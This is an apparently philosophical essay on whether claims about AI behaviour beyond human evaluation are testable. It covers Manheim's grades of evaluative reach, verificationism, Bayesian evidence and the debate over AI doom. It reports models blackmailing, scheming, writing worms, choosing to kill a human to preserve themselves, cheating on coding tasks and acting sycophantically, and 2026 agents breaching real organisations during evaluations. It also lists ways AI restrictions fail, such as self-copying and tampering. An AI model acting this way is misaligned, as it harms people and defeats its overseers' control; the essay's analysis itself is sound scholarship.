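# Testing predictions about behaviour that humans cannot evaluate

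## What it means for behaviour to exceed human evaluation

Some claims about the future concern behaviour that no human could evaluate. A forecaster may say, for example, that an AI system will one day treat illness correctly in ways that every doctor would take for mistakes. In the philosophy of science, such claims raise the question of whether a statement that nobody could check is a prediction at all. They also raise a practical problem, because developers and regulators usually learn what an AI system can do by having competent people look at its work.

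In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a tester in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. One program, Mac Hack VI, wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters, so the tester asks grandmasters to grade how often each program finds the best move or at least avoids a blunder. Manheim thinks these grades would have roughly matched the programs' ranking by strength for decades. The method would have stopped working in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the moves that win. Ten years later, when every engine was stronger than the best humans, the grades would have been meaningless. A program gets full marks by always picking the grandmaster's move, so it loses marks when it finds a better one.

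People rank chess engines by the results of games between them. On Manheim's account, those results show that programs were not far better than the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the climb from human beginner to superhuman level at about 49 years. A grandmaster who played a stronger program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or enormously stronger. Games between engines can settle that, but only because a chess game has a winner, whereas most work has no opponent or final score.

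### Evaluators and their reach

The *evaluator* is the person or group, along with any tools they use, that must judge a piece of behaviour. An evaluator's *evaluative reach* is the set of behaviours they can judge correctly with a given amount of time and a given set of tools. *Unaided reach* covers what they can judge without help, while *aided reach* also includes what they can judge with instruments, software, other experts or other AI systems. *Ground truth* is the correct answer an output would be scored against, whether or not anyone knows it.

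A proof from 2026 illustrates how much aid can matter. In April, Liam Price submitted a solution to a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. The solution came out of his exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of such a set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399.

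Most mathematicians could not simply read and approve Price's submission. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman interpreted the AI's approach and rewrote it in readable form. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) then developed the idea in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The idea is short. A random walk starts from a large number and moves down, each time to a divisor of the number before. A primitive set can contain at most one number on any such walk, so the chances of landing on its members cannot add up to more than 1. The right choice of random steps ties those chances to the terms 1/(*a* log *a*), and the bound follows. Alexeev and colleagues believe that the literature had overlooked the method since 1935. The company Math Inc. wrote out a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. Whether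 humans could evaluate the AI's output therefore depended on who was reading it, how long they had, and whether they accepted a check by Lean.

### Five grades of reach

Behaviour can outrun people to different degrees, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

Grade 1 covers behaviour that people cannot produce but can judge. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, supplies a recent example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication alone. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some other polynomial map undoes the first one, and so no two inputs can share an output. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation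 to 19 July 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that he credited to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

$$f_1 = (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$f_2 = y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$f_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three inputs that all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), where nearly every term vanishes. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but requires no more ingenuity. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that the refutation "can be checked entirely by hand".

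Finding the map was harder. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI. Within two months, van den Essen had a way to find a counterexample using only elementary mathematics. "Cannot produce" is therefore a loose description here, because 87 years without a counterexample does not show that nobody could have produced one.

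In grade 2, people cannot judge the individual steps but can judge the result. Manheim gives the example of driverless cars, which he holds are already safer than human drivers because they get into fewer accidents. People can count accidents without assessing any steering or braking decisions. A test that scores the result and ignores the steps is an *outcome test*. The recorded outcome limits what such a test can show. Manheim doubts that accident counts can distinguish cars that avoid the accidents other drivers cause from cars that do not. And since the cars keep to the speed limit, the counts don't show whether they would still be safer than people at far higher speeds.

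Grade 3 is behaviour that people can judge only with tools or other systems. *A Complete Answer to Erdős Problem 690* (2026) gives a fairly mild example, a proof that its authors reached with the help of several AI models. The problem has a separate case for each whole number *k*. One argument covers every *k* from 4 to 8,600,001, and another covers all larger *k*. Two doctoral students at Peking University checked the proof independently, and a public program checks its numerical inequalities. The program doesn't check the published estimates and the records about prime numbers that the proof cites, so a reader who relies on it has to trust those inputs as well as the program.

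Humans can evaluate Grade 4 behaviour only some time after it occurs. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see any. A year later, the patient has a tumour that an ordinary doctor can diagnose. Anyone who kept the first result can see that it was correct, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check.

In grade 5, no human will ever judge the behaviour. Suppose a system recommends a medicine that would work better and more safely than the doctors' own choice, but the doctors consider it unsuitable for the patient and refuse it. No patient takes the medicine, so there is no recovery to observe. A hospital could have run a trial, but the grade depends only on whether people will judge the behaviour. It leaves open whether there is any behaviour they could not judge.

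### How a better answer comes to count as an error

Manheim's medical cases also matter because evaluators seldom have the ground truth. In medical diagnosis, they score a system by its agreement with human experts on cases the experts have already judged. This does little harm while the experts are clearly better than the system.

Take an invented example. Radiologists examine 1,000 scans and label 50 of them as cancer. Ten further patients have tumours too small for any human to see. Three AI systems then go through the same scans:

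| Scans the system marks as cancer | Correct by the radiologists' labels | Correct once the ten tumours have grown |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that the radiologists labelled | 1,000 | 990 |
| Those 50 and the ten hidden tumours | 990 | 1,000 |
| Those 50 and ten healthy patients | 990 | 980 |

At the time of the test, the system that detects more than the radiologists gets the same score as the system that raises ten false alarms, and both score below the one that copies the radiologists exactly. A low score doesn't justify assuming that a system is better than the experts, because most disagreements with them are probably mistakes, at least while the system is weaker than they are. The labels alone cannot distinguish these mistakes from correct findings that the radiologists missed, but following up the patients can. When doctors refuse to give a treatment, however, there is no outcome to follow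 up.

Manheim observes that people and AI systems now both score perfectly on some of the hardest contest problems in mathematics and programming, so their scores do not show whether one could have gone much further. Chess players have learned to allow for the limits of human judgement, and no longer conclude that an engine is wrong when a top grandmaster disagrees with its move. But they have decades of games to go on, and a radiology department has no equivalent record.

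### Why "superhuman" is not one line

There is probably no single point at which a system becomes superhuman and its behaviour exceeds human evaluation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. Their example lists nematodes, frogs, cats, apes and humans in rising order. On this model, AI systems start below the human level, reach it and then pass it.

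Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well in some and badly in others. Giving it a single score requires deciding how to divide up the tasks and how much each one counts. One reasonable scheme might score its intelligence at 3.56, and another, about as reasonable, would give a very different number. This argument against a single scale is strongest if skill at one kind of task does little to predict skill at another, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is often true between species and to some extent within them. If skills in AI systems were strongly correlated, a single scale would lose less information.

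Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to be *strange intelligence*, with superhuman and subhuman performance side by side, sometimes within one domain. Their main example is image classifiers, which may give a picture an absurd label after a change that no human can see. They cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the data that are invisible to people. The label may still be wrong, but an error that no human would make is poor evidence about everything else the system can do. It therefore doesn't support the critics who have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. One spectacular success, such as a high score on an IQ test, is also poor evidence of human-like ability in every domain.

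*Superhuman isn't well specified* makes a similar point about persuasion. A system might be better than people at getting five-dollar donations but worse at convincing anyone to join a monastery. Whether a system is superhuman has a clear answer in chess, but for persuasion one has to ask a narrower question.

Behaviour can also exceed human ability without exceeding human evaluation, and vice versa. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but a patient person can check its sums. A mediocre program of a million lines may be more than any one reviewer can assess. A claim that some behaviour exceeds human evaluation therefore needs to specify the behaviour and the evaluator.

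### An objection to calling such claims predictions

Call a claim about behaviour outside the reach of a stated evaluator a *beyond-reach claim*. A sceptic can argue that no such claim is a prediction when the stated evaluator is humanity as a whole:

- P1. A claim is a prediction only if someone could tell whether it came true.
- P2. If behaviour exceeds human evaluation, no human could tell whether a claim about it came true.
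- C. Claims about behaviour that exceeds human evaluation are not predictions.

The conclusion follows only if the "someone" in P1 is a human, which we assume for now. The word "evaluate" is more difficult because it can mean judging how good behaviour is or judging whether a claim about it is true, and these are easy to confuse. A grandmaster may not know whether an engine's twentieth move was good, but can still see that the engine won the game, as predicted.

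If "evaluation" in P2 means judging quality, the sceptic still has to show that people who cannot judge how good some behaviour is cannot check any claim about it either. If it means judging whether claims are true, P2 holds more or less by definition. But then showing that the system outperforms people is not enough, and the sceptic must show, for each claim he wants to dismiss, that no human could check it.

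The two meanings come close together when a claim is itself about quality, such as "The system will recommend better treatments than any doctor would." If no doctor can judge the treatments, it is not obvious who could confirm the claim, though the survival of patients who accepted them would seem to be some evidence. Whether that evidence is enough depends on who counts as the "someone" who could tell under P1, what tools they may use, and how long they may wait.

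## When a claim about such behaviour is testable

P1, the sceptic's first premise, was that a claim is a prediction only if someone could tell whether it came true. Philosophers of science debated a very similar claim for much of the 1930s. Most accepted a weaker requirement, because a strict reading of "could tell" excludes claims that nobody wants to give up.

### Verifying, confirming and refuting

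In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if some experience would bear on its truth. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could verify this in practice, because no rocket could take them there to look. But people knew what they would have to see, so Ayer considered the claim verifiable in principle, which was all he required. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, but this didn't change what the claim meant.

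Moritz Schlick was even more permissive. In "Meaning and Verification" (1936), he took "could" to mean logical possibility, so a claim could be verifiable even if technology or the laws of nature ruled out the test. He counted survival after death as an ordinary empirical hypothesis because one can verify it by waiting until one dies. He didn't see it as a problem that the observer might be unable to report back.

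A general law covers an unlimited number of cases, so no amount of checking can verify it completely. In "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37), Rudolf Carnap therefore replaced verification with confirmation, which comes in degrees. He called a sentence confirmable if we know what would support it, and testable if we also know how to check for that support. A similar distinction is useful for claims about AI. A claim is *testable in principle* if some possible observation would count for or against it, and *testable in practice* if someone could make that observation with the means available. Whether a claim is testable in practice can change over time. For example, the claim that a scan shows a tumour too small for radiologists to see becomes testable in practice once the tumour has grown.

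Karl Popper asked instead what separates science from everything else. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he answered that a scientific theory rules out some possible observations, so an observation could refute it. He called this falsifiability. He did not think that unfalsifiable sentences were meaningless, and he allowed that some of them might be true. People who call a claim about AI unfalsifiable often treat this as a reason to think it false, but that does not follow from Popper's account.

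Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory rules out very little on its own, because it yields predictions only together with other assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet had to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed from the calculations, but the planet he proposed does not exist. In both cases he protected Newton's theory with an extra assumption that other people could check separately.

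Auxiliary assumptions matter just as much in tests of AI systems. A developer who concludes that a system is safe because it did nothing harmful during testing assumes that it behaves the same way outside testing. A critic who is unimpressed by the result may assume that the system was hiding something. Either assumption can be legitimate, but each needs some support of its own.

### Evidence as a comparison between rivals

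The Bayesian account of evidence drops the idea that an observation has to settle anything. An observation tests a claim against a rival if the two give it different probabilities. For hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and evidence *E*,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The fraction on the left gives the odds after the evidence, and the last fraction gives the odds before it. The fraction between them is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

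Suppose a system recommends treatments that no doctor is able to judge, and ten patients accept its advice. If the system really is better than the doctors (*H*₁), each patient has an 80% chance of surviving. If it is only as good as they are (*H*₂), the chance is 60%. Nine patients survive. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^9\times 0.2}{0.6^9\times 0.4}\approx 6.7$$

A regulator who first gave *H*₁ a probability of 20% and *H*₂ the other 80% should now give *H*₁ about 62%. If only six patients had survived, the ratio would have been about 0.35, and the regulator's probability for *H*₁ would have fallen to about 8%. The test could therefore have counted against the claim that the system is better, even though nobody assessed any of the treatments.

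But the regulator has considered only one rival hypothesis. Another is that the system may be no better than the doctors, but the patients who trust a machine are healthier to begin with, and 80% of them would have survived anyway. This hypothesis gives every possible result the same probability as *H*₁ does, so the number of volunteers who survive cannot distinguish the two. To do that, the hospital would have to assign patients at random to the system's advice or the doctors'. If the system is no better, the two groups should then survive at about the same rate.

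P1 looks more defensible if we rewrite it to say that a claim is a prediction only if some possible observation would be more probable under the claim than under a stated rival. But then the sceptic's conclusion no longer follows. P2 would have to hold that nothing anyone could observe bears on a claim about behaviour that humans cannot evaluate, and the patients' survival does bear on the claim about treatments. The sceptic could go back to requiring proof, but he would then have to deny that "Every patient who takes this poison will die" is a prediction, because nobody can examine every future patient.

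### Three forms of claim

Some beyond-reach claims are hard to test because of how people word them, whatever the abilities of the system.

"System S will win" is the easiest kind of claim to test, provided that the speaker names the contest and a date. "S will beat the world chess champion in a ten-game match before 2031" is false if S hasn't won such a match by then. Without the date, a defeat wouldn't refute the claim, since S might win a later match. Outside games, the speaker also has to define winning. A company that says its system will "win" at drug discovery might mean that it will find the most approved medicines or that it will find one medicine for a disease that has none, and different results would count against each claim.

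"Some output will be better than anyone can tell" is an existence claim. Such claims are usually easy to verify, because one example is enough, and hard to refute, because a failed search may have missed one. This claim is also hard to verify. If an expert shows that an output is better, then someone can tell, and the output is no longer an example. Finding no example is what we would expect if the claim were true.

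The claim becomes testable if "can tell" means "can tell at the time", because later events may show what nobody could see earlier. Evidence about groups can also help. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 2,000 patients to treatment based on either the system's advice or the doctors', and 80% survive on the system's advice compared with 60% on the doctors'. Some of the system's recommendations were then almost certainly better than the doctors' would have been, but nobody can tell which ones, because any particular survivor might have survived either way.

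The claim "Every output will be safe" has the opposite form. One harmful output refutes it, but no number of harmless ones can prove it. Popper's account suits this kind of claim best, but refuting it requires people to recognise a harmful output when they see one. A reviewer could read a long program that refutes the claim and miss the deliberate weakness in it.

The size of the problem depends on how many harmful outputs reviewers miss. Suppose they examine 3,000 outputs and find no harm. If they would have caught every harmful output, and future outputs are like these, the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000, in the sense that a higher rate would have given this result less than 5% of the time. If they catch only a tenth of harmful outputs, the same result supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 100. Reviewers who don't know what share they catch cannot set a limit, and people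 judging work they cannot evaluate usually don't know that share.

### Two versions of the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis, which has guided much of AI development, shows how wording affects whether a claim is testable. It holds that AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) divide it into two hypotheses and reach different conclusions about whether each is falsifiable.

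The weak version concerns test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it did not see in training. According to this version, loss falls as a power of the computing power *C*:

$$L=aC^{k}$$

Here *a* is a constant and *k* is negative. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on several kinds of task in which *k* falls between −0.07 and −0.35. If *k* is −0.1, ten times the computing power should cut the loss by about 21%. A developer can test this by training the larger model. If the loss levels off, as some critics of language models expect, the weak version is false.

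On the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this the version that people care about, since few would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do. They also consider it unfalsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can always wait for the next model.

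The way researchers score a test can also make a model's ability appear to jump suddenly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take this point from Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues, who found in 2023 that apparent jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared under a different measure. Suppose the answer to a question has ten symbols, all of which must be right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. At 90% per symbol, it will answer about 35% correctly. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement on individual symbols look like a sudden new ability.

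Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are probably a little too strict about unpredictability. If forecasters repeatedly and correctly predicted which abilities would appear and at what amount of computing power, that would count against the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, though a supporter could reply that those abilities weren't the emergent ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend naming exact abilities before training the larger model, and registering the measures and analysis beforehand. This would make the prediction "some new ability will appear" more specific, closer to "S will win".

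They have a further worry that registration would not remove. Tests of human intelligence work partly because people's scores on different tests correlate, which suggests that the tests measure a common ability. The analysis they cite found that language models' scores on IQ tests lack this pattern. A forecast that a model will reach an IQ score of 150 may therefore be testable and still reveal little about the model's intelligence.

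### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The most heated argument about testability in AI concerns the prediction that AI will kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if developers train a superintelligent system with methods like today's, it will have preferences alien to ours and will kill all humans as a side effect of pursuing them.

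Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this is closer to theology than to science. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI systems and hopes eventually to see all work automated. This gives them a commercial interest in the answer, which they partly acknowledge in their opening line about critics who expect their work to destroy the world.

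They call a theory of how training works functionally unfalsifiable if it has consequences only for future superintelligent systems, "with no testable predictions about earlier systems". They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with these developments.

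Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, in an online appendix to the book. Barnett and colleagues list six items from it:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
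- Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this behaviour is what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues consider every item distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a person. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" explains the list better, and add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, much as wild antisemitism is rare among people.

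The two sides compare the alien-drives theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with the theory that it is easy to make AI systems nice, which they attribute to the AI companies, while their critics contrast it with the theory that the drives are human. Suppose, for illustration, that a list like this one has a probability of 10% if making systems nice is easy, and 60% if their drives are either alien or human. The list then favours alien drives over easy niceness by 6 to 1 but does not distinguish alien drives from human ones. Both sides could therefore be right, because the list can be evidence for the alien-drives theory against the companies' view without giving any reason to call the drives alien.

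Barnett and colleagues go further and claim that the list is evidence for human drives over alien ones. This is harder to show because developers train language models on large amounts of human writing, so a system with alien drives might also blackmail people the way a human would. Human behaviour also varies so widely that a theory of human drives needs to specify what behaviour would count against it.

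Their two complaints are also in some tension. They write that chatbots rarely, if ever, plot to kill everyone, although the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. If the theory does predict it, then the theory is falsifiable, and the behaviour of existing systems counts against it. They could more consistently argue that the theory had testable consequences until its defenders added assumptions to protect it.

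One such assumption concerns friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to talk that way, which makes friendly talk about equally probable whether its motives are good or bad. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone. But we dismiss the poisoning theory because we already know a great deal about coworkers and cookies, and so gave it a tiny probability before the cookies arrived. The two sides disagree about how probable bad motives are in an AI system before we see it being friendly.

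Barnett and colleagues expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get than evolution achieved with humans. They reason that evolution shapes the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts all the connections in a neural network directly. People can test this theory on existing models by changing the training data and seeing how the behaviour changes. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that trained behaviour is predictable, and the results would be direct evidence on that point, though the results might not hold for a far stronger system.

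### Can only one side be unfalsifiable?

Barnett had made the charge before the Mechanize essay, in a 2024 comment on the communications strategy that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) posted that May. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, argued with Barnett in the comments. In a later summary of his position, he said that one can call a theory unfalsifiable only as shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some other theory, in which case the other theory is unfalsifiable too.

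A similar exchange appears in the comments on *OpenAI could help x risk by wagering itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called 1a3orn argued that anyone who foresees doom by asteroid should be able to say where in the sky the asteroid will appear, and that a theory of intelligence good enough to justify 99% confidence in doom should likewise yield some precise predictions before then. Another commenter replied by comparing the situation to a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who expects the fire to kill the dog has made plenty of successful predictions that someone who thought the fire would go out did not. But neither he nor someone who expects the fire to grow but somehow spare the dog has yet made a successful prediction that the other did not.

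The same commenter listed forecasts from about a decade earlier that had held up well, such as that general AI would arrive within our lifetimes and that companies would sacrifice safety in a race to build it. These are a reason to take the forecasters seriously, but they are weaker evidence for doom, because someone can believe both that powerful AI is coming and that it will go well. A third commenter noted that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already predicted general AI back in the 1990s, and that the institute had been mostly wrong about how it would be developed. The forecasts are therefore evidence mainly against people who expected AI to make little progress.

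In Popper's sense, a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. An escape would verify the claim that a system will one day escape its developers' control and refute the claim that no system ever will. A period without an escape, however long, would refute neither. The first claim therefore cannot be falsified in any limited time, while the second could be falsified on any day.

Kokotajlo answered that a day without an escape is still slight evidence against the first claim, though how slight depends on the details. If the theory behind the claim gives a 1% chance of escape each year and the rival theory gives none, ten years without an escape produce a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. Evidence against one theory is always evidence for the other. But one theory can be at much greater risk of being refuted than the other, and complaints about unfalsifiability are usually about this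 difference.

The thesis that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence would be false if someone built one by present methods and people survived. But its defenders would have to say how capable a system must be to count and how long people must survive. Otherwise, they could always reply that the system wasn't superintelligent or hadn't acted yet. If the thesis is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Schlick would have accepted it as verifiable in principle, but the test is useless in practice because the defenders' main point is that people should not run the experiment.

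### Hard to test does not mean false

Any evidence about whether AI will kill everyone is also evidence about whether it won't, so if we can observe none for now, its absence cannot make both outcomes less likely. People then have to base their probabilities on other reasons, some of which may be good. One reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

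That is a better defence of the claim than of great confidence in it. A long argument about untested systems has many steps that could fail, so 1a3orn can reasonably demand intermediate predictions from somebody who is 99% sure. The demand isn't decisive, since endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the paths to them. It also has much less force against somebody who thinks the risk is 10% and wants more caution.

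Mathematical models let researchers study human extinction from AI without risking it, but Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI* why such models may be uninformative. They examine a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, if an AI system pursues it to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

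They introduce their method with an example in which Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle Alice and Bob's disagreement, however accurate it is in other respects. A useful model has to include whatever Bob's argument depends on, but it can be unrealistic in other ways.

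The argument for extinction runs as follows. People will specify their values imperfectly. An imperfect goal gives a powerful agent reasons to tear up its environment for resources, and enough of this would kill everyone. Restrictions won't stop it, because the world offers too many ways around them. Kovarik and colleagues derive a requirement from each step:

| Step in the argument | What a model must include |
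|---|---|
| People specify their values imperfectly | Things such as "human" and "harm" are not ready-made parts of the model |
| The agent disrupts its environment | The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything |
| The disruption kills everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction |
| Restrictions on the agent fail | At least one way around them exists, such as acting through other agents, self-copying, tampering with the restriction or exploiting something the designer did not know |

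The modeller must also have tried to represent reality with some accuracy. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is close to the best. They can do this for simple toy problems and some variants of poker, but these lack much of what the table requires. The real world meets every requirement in the table but is far too complicated for such proofs. Experiments with real AI systems are an alternative, but Kovarik and colleagues think that informative ones might require ever more powerful systems, which would increase any danger. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

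If Kovarik and colleagues are right about the models, the fact that no tractable model has shown an extinction is not evidence for or against the pessimists' view. Such models would not have shown one whether or not the pessimists are right, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. But this conclusion depends on the conjecture that every model meeting all the requirements would be intractable. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, but Kovarik and colleagues don't prove the conjecture, and they allow that researchers might split the problem into parts small enough to study separately.

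The wording of their law also makes it hard to refute. If an AI system pursues a goal very hard and nobody dies, one can say that it did not pursue the goal to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues mention a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause disaster. That version could be refuted at a level of optimisation short of the extreme, but nobody can test it until someone supplies the estimate.

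### The agent incidents of 2026

After Barnett and colleagues published their essay, AI agents under evaluation broke into the computers of real organisations. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

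These incidents are evidence against the theory that it is easy to make AI systems nice, if that theory means that agents will reliably stay within their instructions. But the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. The agents were taking part in hacking exercises, so they were supposed to attack something, but they attacked the wrong target. Where a test was misconfigured, it is also unclear how easily a model could tell that a target was real.

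The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether the drives are alien or human. People break into computers too, so the attacks are consistent with human drives. They also fit the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose list already included a model that wrote computer worms. Both sides can therefore claim to have expected something like these attacks, and neither had published probabilities that would show which side expected them more.

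The attack on Hugging Face may count more against Barnett and colleagues' optimism about fixing problems as they arise. They argued that successive versions of GPT had become dramatically more controllable because OpenAI released them, observed the faults and corrected them. An unauthorised attack on an outside company seems inconsistent with that degree of control. But people discovered the attack, survived it and could study it in detail, which is how Barnett and colleagues say technologies become safer. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all this too, since they expect the fatal failure only once a system is too powerful for anyone to correct.

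For a better test, people would have had to commit to predictions in advance. *OpenAI could help x risk by wagering itself* suggests that an AI company should publicly stake its reputation on a testable claim about its ability to control its systems, so that it could not deny a failure. If OpenAI had announced in June 2026 that none of its agents would get out of a test environment that year, the attack in July would have refuted it. To learn about the agents' drives, Mechanize and its opponents would have to agree on a harder question, such as how often agents will exceed their permissions when doing so cannot improve their score. They would then have to write down different numbers before anyone runs the test.

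## The difference between conceiving and intuiting

People can think about things they cannot picture. Anyone can picture an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, so nobody had trouble understanding what had happened in the incidents of 2026. Other beyond-reach claims concern behaviour that nobody can picture, and people sometimes dismiss them for that reason.

Something is *conceivable* to a person if they can describe it without detecting a contradiction, and can therefore reason about it. It is *intuitable* if they can grasp it directly, by picturing it, recognising an instance or sensing what comes next. What is conceivable or intuitable depends on the person and what they have learned. The description of something conceivable can still contain a contradiction that nobody has detected yet.

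### From the thousand-sided figure to the fourth dimension

In the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes compares a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understands both equally easily, but he can picture only the triangle's sides. When he tries to imagine the chiliagon, he gets a confused image that would do just as well for a figure with ten thousand sides, so the image doesn't help him work out how the two differ. Calculation shows one difference between them. The angles of a figure with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so each angle is 179.64 degrees in a regular chiliagon and 179.964 degrees in a regular figure with ten thousand sides.

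Immanuel Kant turned this into a distinction between two kinds of representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant* quotes his definitions, in which an intuition relates directly to a single object, while a concept relates to objects through a feature that many can share. In the *Analytic of Concepts*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant adds that human intuition is always sensible, meaning that it contains only the ways objects affect us. We can therefore think of things that we cannot intuit, but Kant did not conclude that such things are possible. He found no contradiction in the concept of a figure enclosed by two straight lines, but considered the figure impossible because nobody can construct it in space.

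The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), imagined intelligent beings who live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. If the surface is a sphere, their straightest lines are circles like the equator, and any two of these cross at two points and enclose a region. These beings would therefore find Kant's impossible figure ordinary, as long as we let them call their lines straight.

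Helmholtz held that to represent something to oneself, one must be able to imagine the whole series of sense impressions one would have of it. He thought some curved spaces met this demanding standard. In a space he called pseudospherical, which curves like a saddle, the most distant objects would seem to a visitor from our world to be only, say, a hundred feet away. They would seem to grow as he approached, and two lines that had looked parallel would spread apart as he followed them. In a spherical space, he would see the back of his own head behind everything else. But Helmholtz thought humans could not represent a fourth dimension at all, any more than someone born blind can represent colours. Humans can still calculate with a fourth dimension, because *n* numbers fix the position of a point in a space of *n* dimensions.

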